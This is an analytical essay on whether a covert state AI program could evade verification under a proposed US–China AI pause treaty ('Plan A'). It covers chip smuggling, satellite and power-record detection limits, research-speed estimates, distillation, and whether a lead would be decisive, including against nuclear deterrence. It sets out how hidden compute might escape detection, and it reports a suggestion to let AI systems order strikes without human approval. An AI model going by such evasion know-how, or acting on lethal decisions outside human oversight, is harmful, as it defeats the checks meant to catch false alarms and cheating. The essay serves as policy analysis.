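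Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty, with errors in both directions. It probably overstates the danger because a smuggler only has to get chips across a border. Selling them inside China is legal, and buyers can run them openly. Permit documents for 39 Chinese data centres, for example, listed a combined 115,000 restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to declare those sites, and inspectors would visit them. The smuggled chips also went to many different buyers, so smuggling 660,000 H100e is very different from building a single program with that many.

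On the other hand, most known smugglers were traders seeking profit. A government could put far more money and skill into smuggling, and China's may already have done so. According to Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, a Romanian news report, China's spy agency has run a secret campaign to help Chinese companies get advanced chips, and details are only now emerging, years after it began. China also makes its own AI chips, which don't have to cross a border.

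### From a signal to a finding

The detection lag lasts until someone has collected a signal, analysts have worked out what it means and who is responsible, and leaders have accepted their conclusion. A detection method can be quick at one of these steps and slow at another.

Chip accounting compares the number of chips a company bought with the number it can show. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to only about 86,000, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show where the chips went, and investigators are still arguing about it. In the Supermicro case, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to one customer long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

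Chip accounting also depends on an accurate first declaration. If a country leaves chips out of it, later counts can match it exactly and still be wrong. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A's supposedly trustless verification would rely on each country's initial declaration of its compute, as well as on inspectors, standards of evidence and bodies to settle disputes. Many of the systems this verification needs don't exist yet.

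Inspections are strongest on attribution, because an inspector who finds a rack of undeclared chips has little left to interpret. The difficulty is knowing which building to visit. At declared sites, inspectors could be present all the time. MIRI points out that every American nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors, and suggests placing auditors inside former AI labs in the same way. These auditors would notice forbidden work there, but could learn about a secret site elsewhere only from indirect signs, such as staff who disappear.

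Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, and they work well on large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in satellite images, but missed the four below it. The sample was small and came from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could fully rule out even a data centre with 100,000 H100e if its owner were actively hiding it, although hiding one that large would be difficult.

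Electricity records are useful for the same range of sizes, but they produce too many candidate sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and probably missed some in China. Cryptocurrency mines have a similar steady load, and the United States alone has at least 137, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Someone has to check each candidate, and power records are usually available only if the local utility cooperates.

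Human sources can reveal what a building is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and official interviews as ways to learn how capable a secret system is. It also considers cyber espionage, which it rates as moderately feasible within one to three years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 promising mechanisms and groups those aimed at covert projects separately.

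One MIRI author thinks that hundreds of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies may be critical to frontier work. If 500 such people have to account for their time, a secret program will have trouble hiring them. This safeguard weakens as AI systems take over more of the research. A single defector can also end years of uncertainty, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons program, but no treaty can guarantee that one will come forward.

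Even good evidence of cheating may not lead to action in time. Under Plan A, a country that catches its rival cheating is supposed to destroy the rival's data centres, even though it would lose its own. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is most concerned about whether a government would go through with this step. Late in the pause, when AI could advance very quickly, a few days of deliberation might be too long. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems give the order without human approval. That would avoid the delay, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

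Fear of a false alarm can also make leaders hesitate. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert program. A government that shares this view will want very strong evidence before it acts.

### Turning a yearly chance into a lag

Suppose a covert program runs the same risk of exposure in every month that it operates. If its chance of exposure within a year is p, the average time until exposure is:

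```
expected time = −1 / ln(1 − p)   years
```

Gan uses the same arithmetic for the risk of an AI catastrophe, where a 1 percent monthly risk compounds to about 11 percent over a year. If a covert program has a 1 percent chance of being exposed each month, exposure takes 100 months on average. The yearly chances below are invented.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Average time until exposure | Still hidden after 2 years | Still hidden after 5 years |
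|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8.3 years | 79% | 55% |
| 25% | 3.5 years | 56% | 24% |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 25% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.6 years | 4% | 0.03% |

The average time to detection can be misleading. If each covert program had a 25 percent chance of being detected each year, half would be found within 2.4 years, but almost a quarter would stay hidden for at least five.

The table covers only the wait for a usable signal. If analysts then need four months to attribute it and leaders need another two to accept it, detection takes six months longer. In the earlier example, the other side had a response window of 18 months. For a 90 percent chance of a finding in time, the yearly chance of exposure would have to be 78 percent if attribution and acceptance took no time, and 90 percent if they took six months.

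Several mediocre detection methods can together give a decent chance of exposing a covert program. If satellites, chip accounting and human sources each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a program in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 49 percent. The gain is smaller when one method depends on another. For example, inspectors who visit only the sites that satellite analysts flag will not find a site the analysts missed.

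Programs also differ in their risk of exposure. Suppose half are clumsy, with a 50 percent chance of exposure each year, and half are careful, with a 5 percent chance. An outsider would see an average of 27.5 percent in the first year and might expect programs to stay hidden for about three years. The true average is more than ten years, because the careful programs last so long. A program that has survived for five years has a 96 percent chance of being a careful one. Governments that estimate their detection rate from the cheats they have caught will therefore be too optimistic. The same would be true of estimates based on the arms violations of the last century.

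### Do the hidden chips matter less over time?

Each year without a detection is evidence that no covert program exists. If a government initially sees a 30 percent chance that its rival has one, and any such program would have a 25 percent chance of exposure each year, then ten years without exposure should reduce its suspicion to about 2 percent. With the mixture of clumsy and careful programs, the figure is 11 percent. Suspicion falls in both cases, but much of it can remain if a skilled cheater would leave few traces. Plan A's planners expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert program exists, partly because they expect better technology by then, including reliable lie detectors.

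The chips also wear out. MIRI's author expects failures and continued monitoring to reduce the number of unmonitored chips, but knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last. If a tenth failed each year and the program couldn't replace them, 500,000 H100e would shrink to 295,000 in five years.

Better methods could easily outweigh chip failures. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, the program makes up for its failed chips as long as its methods get 11 percent more out of each working chip every year. If methods improved by 50 percent a year, the 295,000 H100e surviving after five years would do the work of about 2.2 million. Restricting chips wouldn't necessarily stop this progress. In early research that MIRI's author cites, about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power to develop and test than 16 H100s provide.

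A covert program can also use methods that leak from outside. Plan A therefore restricts progress in algorithms during the pause and gets most of its progress from more compute, which a covert program can't copy. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033, according to Forethought, so a hidden stock that stayed at 500,000 H100e would fall from 0.25 percent of the world total to 0.0025 percent. That would help if the danger from a covert program depends on how its compute compares with everyone else's, but much less if the program needs only a certain amount of compute to build something dangerous.

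In that case, the amount of hidden compute matters more than its share of the total, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the requirement drops, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. If a dangerous program needed 100,000 H100e when a treaty began and the requirement halved every year, it would fall below 10,000 after a little over three years, and satellites can't reliably detect programs that small.

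## How fast would covert training become a capability lead?

A covert program with 500,000 H100e could break an AI limit within hours, but it might need years to get ahead of everyone else. Training one forbidden model mostly takes chips and electricity. To build a lead, the program has to keep finding better methods until its models surpass the frozen frontier, the most advanced capability anyone reached before a pause. Programs that comply stay at that level.

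### Training one forbidden model

At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. The table applies this 90-day figure to three of the earlier estimates of hidden compute.

| Hidden compute | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 3 × 10^25 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
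| 500,000 H100e | 1.6 × 10^27 | 83 minutes | 6 days |
| 2.8 million H100e | 8.7 × 10^27 | 15 minutes | 25 hours |

MIRI's ceiling is 10^24 operations, so any of these programs could easily break it. The last column matters more since Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders had assumed Anthropic used far more compute.

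backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the disclosure is bad news for treaties that rely on counting chips. The figure covers all stages of training, so nothing large needs to be added to it. With Anthropic's methods and data, a program with 500,000 H100e could have trained such a model in under a week.

Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models having used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, that newer methods could now produce an equally capable model with 10^26, and that Anthropic's next big model might take 1.5 × 10^27. On those guesses, 500,000 H100e could train a match for the next big model in about three months, while 10,000 would need almost 12 years.

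Anthropic no longer treats 10^26 operations as a safe threshold for regulation. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The new threshold is still ten times MIRI's ceiling.

A covert program might not need to train a model from scratch. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but Faisal reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. A government with a copy of a strong model could therefore improve it considerably through reinforcement learning alone.

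Frontier models may also take more compute to train by the time a treaty starts. If the best models of 2029 take 10^28 operations, a covert program with 500,000 H100e would need about 19 months to train one, and the result would only match what rivals already had.

### Doing research with fewer chips

AI researchers come up with ideas and use compute to test them. Research elasticity describes how much faster they make progress with more compute. Quadrupling compute speeds up research by about half at an elasticity of 0.3, doubles its speed at 0.5, and quadruples it at 1.

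Plan A assumes that about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research when its deal begins in 2029. A covert program with 500,000 H100e would then have one two-hundredth of the research compute behind the frontier. If the two are otherwise equal, the time the program needs to make one year of frontier progress is:

```
years  =  (frontier research compute / covert research compute)^elasticity
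```

At an elasticity of 0.5, that is the square root of 200, or about 14 years.

| Elasticity | 10,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 14 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 10,000 years | 200 years | 36 years |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the elasticity well or tested whether one value would apply across a two-hundredfold gap.

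People who model AI research tend to choose values near the middle. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With equal labour and 1/200 of the compute, a year of frontier progress would take about 11 years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight, which gives the 14-year figure.

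Equal labour is a generous assumption for a secret program, which can't advertise jobs or let its staff publish. If the program had a tenth of the frontier's research labour, the 11 years in Greenblatt's model would become 38.

The formula also leaves out the growth of training runs. Before a pause, models improve because developers find better methods and train on more compute each year. Cotra's figures imply that better methods accounted for half to two thirds of Anthropic's earlier progress. A program with a fixed stock of chips has to make up the rest through research, which would lengthen 14 years to 21 to 28 years.

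### Plan A's estimate of more than a decade

*Introducing Plan A* reports that the planners calculated a covert program would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors so quickly that progress escapes human control.

The planners' estimate looks like the 14 years above, but the two figures measure different things. The estimate is the time to an intelligence explosion, and it assumes that China has hidden all 3 million H100e that the planners' search would miss. With that many chips and an elasticity of 0.5, the simple formula gives a little under six years of secret work for each year of frontier progress at the pre-treaty pace. A decade would therefore yield less than two years of progress. Whether that would be enough for an intelligence explosion depends on how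 close the frontier was to one when the treaty began.

The planners also assume that compute is a key driver of progress and that governments slow the spread of better methods. In their scenario, the United States and China raise a shared capability ceiling in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade at about the level of the best human experts. Until then, a covert program has to get ahead of lawful developers who have far more chips.

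The planners therefore want the two governments to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI within the decade, before a covert program could develop it.

### Borrowing other people's methods

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model takes 10^27 operations one year, training an equally capable model the next year would take about 1.7 × 10^26. Epoch AI makes such estimates by comparing models' capabilities with their training compute and attributing to software any capability gains that extra compute doesn't explain.

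A covert program can't expect its own work to produce sixfold gains a year, because that rate reflects the whole frontier's work. If its research goes at one fourteenth of the frontier's speed, its efficiency grows by about 14 percent a year, barely enough to offset a tenth of its chips failing each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, its efficiency would grow by 44 percent a year.

Leaks from lawful research could matter much more than anything the program invents. If published or stolen methods raised the program's efficiency by 20 percent a year on top of its own 14 percent, it would achieve a sixfold gain, equal to one year of frontier software progress, in about six years instead of 14. If leaks raised efficiency by 50 percent a year, it would take about three years and four months.

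Plan A, by AI Futures Project, makes AI research public, partly so that neither side can build a secret lead in ideas. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, one critic wants legal penalties for spreading advanced techniques, with Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it. So secrecy might keep a discovery from smaller groups but not from the two governments most able to cheat.

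A third participant in the discussion would rather restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. It would slow every research group, including a secret one that could no longer buy chips. But a hidden stock of a given size would also be a larger share of the remaining chips.

backslashN objects that publishing methods was only supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters are large enough. Another commenter in the thread concluded that Plan A's pause couldn't last as long as its planners hoped. This seems right as far as one-off training runs go. It doesn't follow that a covert program could invent the next generation of methods quickly.

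Some methods help much less in small runs than in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A researcher testing it on a few chips might see little gain and discard it. A large covert program could still use such a technique if someone else had discovered it.

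Davidson thinks this effect only slightly exaggerates the rate of progress, because companies probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old. In another of Davidson's examples, efficiency improves about 3.3-fold over a year if training runs triple in size and 2.5-fold if they stay the same size.

Better data may be harder to restrict than better algorithms. A government can download public datasets before a treaty starts and keep them indefinitely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

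If the two gains in Patel and Han's experiment multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, much less than the sixfold estimate. But their runs used at most 10^19 operations and left out reinforcement learning. They also used only public recipes, while the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. A covert program might improve at the slower rate if it relied on published work, and at the faster rate if it had good spies.

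### How much research needs a large cluster?

The elasticity could be low, because about two thirds of sampled innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s. About two thirds also used fewer than 10^22 operations for their experiments, which 16 H100s could complete in 18 days. A program with 10,000 H100 equivalents could run 625 experiments at once, each using 16 H100s.

This evidence probably understates how much compute research takes. The sample consists of innovations that worked, and researchers usually test many ideas that don't. If only one idea in 50 works, finding it can take a lot of compute even when each test takes little. Developers also have to check that an improvement in a small model also works in a large one. A covert program would have to do that on its hidden chips, since inspectors would be watching the declared ones.

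The remaining third matters too, because if a few expensive discoveries account for most of the gains, a program could match the frontier on most innovations and still fall far behind. The elasticity would then be low for routine improvements and much higher for the ones that create a lead.

### When AI does the research

A covert program short of people could use AI systems to do some of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI had accelerated work at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the current acceleration.

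The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure.

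If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, set out the steps:

1. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so methods had to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Labour is only half of what goes into finding better methods in Cotra's model, so it had to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
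3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the required speedup to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic employees informally put their own speedup at about 12 times, which fits, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity. It is also unclear what such numbers mean. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the company meant by it. On one reading, Mythos helps as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. In Greenblatt's model, that would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast.

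Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Allowing for this extra research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that doesn't rule out growth in the chips used for experiments. A covert program could copy the AI assistants but couldn't order more chips to go with them. If Tadepalli is right, the program would get well under half of Anthropic's acceleration, or at least much less than a doubling of speed.

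In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), another sceptic suggests that the whole trend may have a different cause. The blogger notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, before AI systems were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025, so it may be the same one-off improvement arriving later. If so, a covert program that already had the methods for training reasoning models could expect little further acceleration.

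Anthropic's AI systems work alongside human researchers, so METR's assessment applies better to a covert program with some human researchers than to one that tried to do without them. The assessment may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Could a small program run away?

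Full automation would make chips more important because the researchers would run on them too. A program with a two-hundredth of the frontier's chips would have a two-hundredth as many AI researchers and run a two-hundredth as many experiments. The exponents in Greenblatt's model add up to 1, so the program would again take 200 years to match one year of progress at an equally automated frontier.

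An automated frontier with 100 million H100e might achieve far more in a year than human researchers ever did, so a covert project could be dangerous even at a two-hundredth of that speed. Under a pause the frontier also isn't moving, so even a slow project would gain ground relative to it.

The program's own speed could also change as its AI researchers improve. Davidson uses a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, depending on whether each improvement in the AI researchers speeds up the work by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down.

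Suppose a covert program has automated its research and needs four years to double its efficiency for the first time. If r is above 1 and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the program completes five doublings in about 13 years. In theory it would complete infinitely many before year 20, though physical limits would prevent this. If r is below 1 and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, five doublings take about 30 years. Because the first doubling takes four years in both cases, even an inspector who learned its length couldn't tell which course the program was on.

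Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that this kind of feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. But most of the evidence comes from years when compute was growing quickly, while a covert program would be limited to roughly the chips it started with.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The elasticity is the largest uncertainty in the simple formula. For a program with 500,000 H100e, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 1 increases the estimated time from 5 years to 200. The number of hidden chips matters less. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from 10,000 chips to 2.8 million cuts the time from 100 years to 6. Leaks worth 50 percent a year cut the time by about a factor of four. The effect of automation is harder to compare with these because, if r is above 1, a program's early speed is a poor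 guide to its later speed.

The answer also depends on the date of the treaty. The 14-year figure compares the covert program with 100 million H100e, more than four times as many as existed in the world at the end of 2025. If governments acted when developers were using only 5 million for research, a covert program with 500,000 would have a tenth of the frontier's compute and would need about three years to make a year of frontier progress. Hiding that many chips from a smaller total would be harder, but a state that managed it would be much closer to the frontier's speed.

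Some of the disagreement between published estimates arises because they measure different things. Kaplan's figure describes single training runs, the sixfold estimate describes progress by the whole industry, and Plan A's decade ends in an intelligence explosion. Frontier models could be cheap to train even if a small program is slow to improve on them.

The speed of a covert program also determines how good detection has to be. Suppose a program has a 25 percent chance of being exposed each year. If it needs 14 years to gain a year's lead, the chance that it is exposed before then is 98 percent. If it needs five years, the chance is 76 percent, and if leaks shorten that to three years and four months, it is 62 percent. The other side would still need time to respond after the exposure.

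## Would the lead last, and would it be decisive?

A covert program might need years to get one year ahead, and it could lose that lead within months if others managed to copy its work. Chinese developers usually match a given American model in less than a year, with far less compute. But they can use and study the American models, which outsiders can't do with a model that a government keeps secret. Even a lasting lead would matter little until its owner turned it into weapons, intelligence or wealth.

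### Why a small lead might grow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological or other advantage large enough to dominate the whole world. A smaller lead is still decisive if the other side cannot restore its position.

Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI goes from human-level ability to something far greater. If this takes decades, several projects will probably get there at about the same time, but if it takes days, the first project to start may finish before any other begins. Two later essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, examined how rapid progress could give a country with even a small lead a decisive advantage, as Pruet, Makanju and colleagues note in *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security figures.

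Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's advances six months later. If AI researchers then make progress ten times as fast, the same six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The leader would have six months to exploit this very large advantage. If it didn't, and progress then levelled off, the follower would catch up.

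A leader could also use hacking to hold its rival back, by corrupting its training runs or stealing its best methods. Bostrom listed hacking among the abilities that would make a superintelligence powerful. A lead of a few months in hacking can already matter a lot, judging by tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scored how far each got towards a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, scored 21 percent. Yet CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability as similar to that of an American model released only four months earlier.

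The weaker side's models are also getting better at hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A state that is behind might use such a model to steal the leader's work. AI-assisted hacking could therefore lengthen a lead or end it, depending on who has the better security.

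### How far behind the followers are

According to the most recent measurements, Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are roughly four to eight months behind the best American or closed ones.

| Measured by | Comparison | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to late 2025 |
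| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months | April 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 months | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

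Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the rows partly measure the same gap. In August, Britain's government AI institute reached a similar figure for hacking, four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The length of a gap in months depends on how one measures it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three methods. Suppose the leader's January model scores 140, its July model scores 150, and a follower's September model scores 146. The follower is eight months behind measured from the January model and two months behind measured from the July model. A straight line between the leader's two scores gives a gap of about four and a half months, and scaling01 prefers to fit lines like this.

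The measured gap also depends on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93 percent. On a programming test that CAISI has never published, they scored 42 and 80 percent. The performance gap of around 3 percent reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) therefore doesn't translate into a number of months. All these comparisons leave out models that developers haven't shown to anyone.

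The gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed unevenly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by an American think tank, tracks it on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, halving about every five months. By November 2025 it had grown again to about 9, and a later comparison puts it at 5. The initial decline was much faster than the erosion rate of 0.5 a year in the earlier model. But the leaders kept making new advances, and a cheater that kept racing after being discovered could do the same.

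### Catching up with a model nobody can use

Followers currently catch up on small budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. If the rate of progress scales with the square root of compute (an elasticity of 0.5), a company working alone with a tenth of the leader's compute would progress about a third as fast and fall another 16 months behind over two years. The actual gap is much smaller, so either compute matters less than the formula assumes or the followers get much of their progress from the leaders.

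One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could undercut American chip controls. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of copying from real Chinese engineering gains.

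In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A covert program that violated a treaty would release nothing to copy, so the honest side would have to catch up through espionage and its own research alone. The gaps of four to eight months between public competitors probably understate how long that would take.

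Keeping a discovery secret does not always stop others from making it. British intelligence kept public-key cryptography secret for years before academics rediscovered and published it. Pruet and colleagues use this example to argue that a capable AI might work out a rival's technical secrets without stealing anything. A side that learns a breakthrough is possible also has a reason to look for it.

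The honest side would have many more chips than the covert program, but it might not catch up, because after discovery the cheating state could start using its declared chips again too. With an elasticity of 0.5, a side with four times as many chips in total would do research twice as fast. Suppose the faster side makes one year of progress a year. If that were the honest side, it would close a one-year lead in two years. If it were the cheater, its lead would double over the same period. A Chinese lead over the United States might therefore fade while an American lead over China grew, as long as the United States had more chips.

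### From a better model to a stronger state

A government with a superior model has to find uses for it, build the resulting equipment and train people to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared a military that can't absorb it to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Factories, test ranges and fleets take years to build and are visible in satellite images.

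The American nuclear monopoly shows that a technical lead can be slow to turn into control. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly gave the United States some bargaining power but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

AI might shorten these delays. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040, scientists would have made as much progress as they would have in a century at the old pace. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have entered service, and the fleet would have been designed for conditions that no longer held. Still, the other side would have most of that decade to notice new sensors and respond.

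Some uses of AI, such as breaking codes, planning operations and attacking networks, need no factories because the model can run in an existing data centre. In planning, a small improvement might have a sudden effect. Suppose a plan for moving supplies looks good for five steps but leads to disaster on the sixth. A commander whose AI looks only four steps ahead will walk into this trap, and an opponent whose AI looks seven steps ahead can set it. Pruet and colleagues think military advantage could jump in this way once one side's planning passes the depth of a typical trap.

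The treaty affects how quickly a secret model could become useful. If the treaty keeps chips and robots scarce, a cheater has to build its new industry in the open. Under Plan A, compute grows, which shrinks a covert program's share of the total but would also let a government connect a secret model to large existing data centres and factories.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A lead could be decisive in war if it let one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used, and China's military researchers worry about this. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report, published on 23 November, for which Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy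 of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The studies are good evidence of what Chinese experts fear, but they don't show that AI can find the missiles.

A country that destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear arsenal would still be exposed to retaliation. China has about 620 warheads. If a surprise attack had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, about six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.2 percent. Only a government that badly wanted victory would risk six nuclear explosions on its cities.

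This calculation treats every warhead as a separate target, which is too favourable to the defender. Several warheads may share a missile or a submarine, and a breakthrough in tracking submarines or jamming communications could disable many at once. Missile defences might then stop the few that remained. But nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so even a confident leader would have to trust a system that had never been used in a real attack.

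The defender can also adapt. China has built about 320 launch silos in its northern deserts, and in July it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. It is testing AI to help its missiles get past defences, and forecasters widely expect its arsenal to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed warheads, so they would be harder to disarm than China. Beijing therefore has more to fear from an American lead than Washington would have from an equal Chinese lead.

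If a country's nuclear weapons survived, they would protect it from conquest but not from falling behind economically. Pat Fitch, deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that whoever secretly used AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world economy. A state might accept years of economic decline without ever reaching a point where a nuclear threat would be believable.

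### How to tell how much a lead is worth

A lead that decides the contest, one that brings a few years of bargaining power and one that hardly matters would leave different evidence.

| Value of the lead | What the leader can do | What others would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Keep its advantage whatever the other side does | The gap keeps growing although the other side is racing at full speed, or the leader can reliably disable its nuclear forces |
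| Temporary bargaining power | Demand better terms until the other side catches up | The leader puts new weapons or industries into use before the other side can copy or counter them, but the gap then narrows |
| Little | Gain prestige and some sales | The other side matches each new model before the leader has built much with it |

The current American restrictions offer a partial test. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

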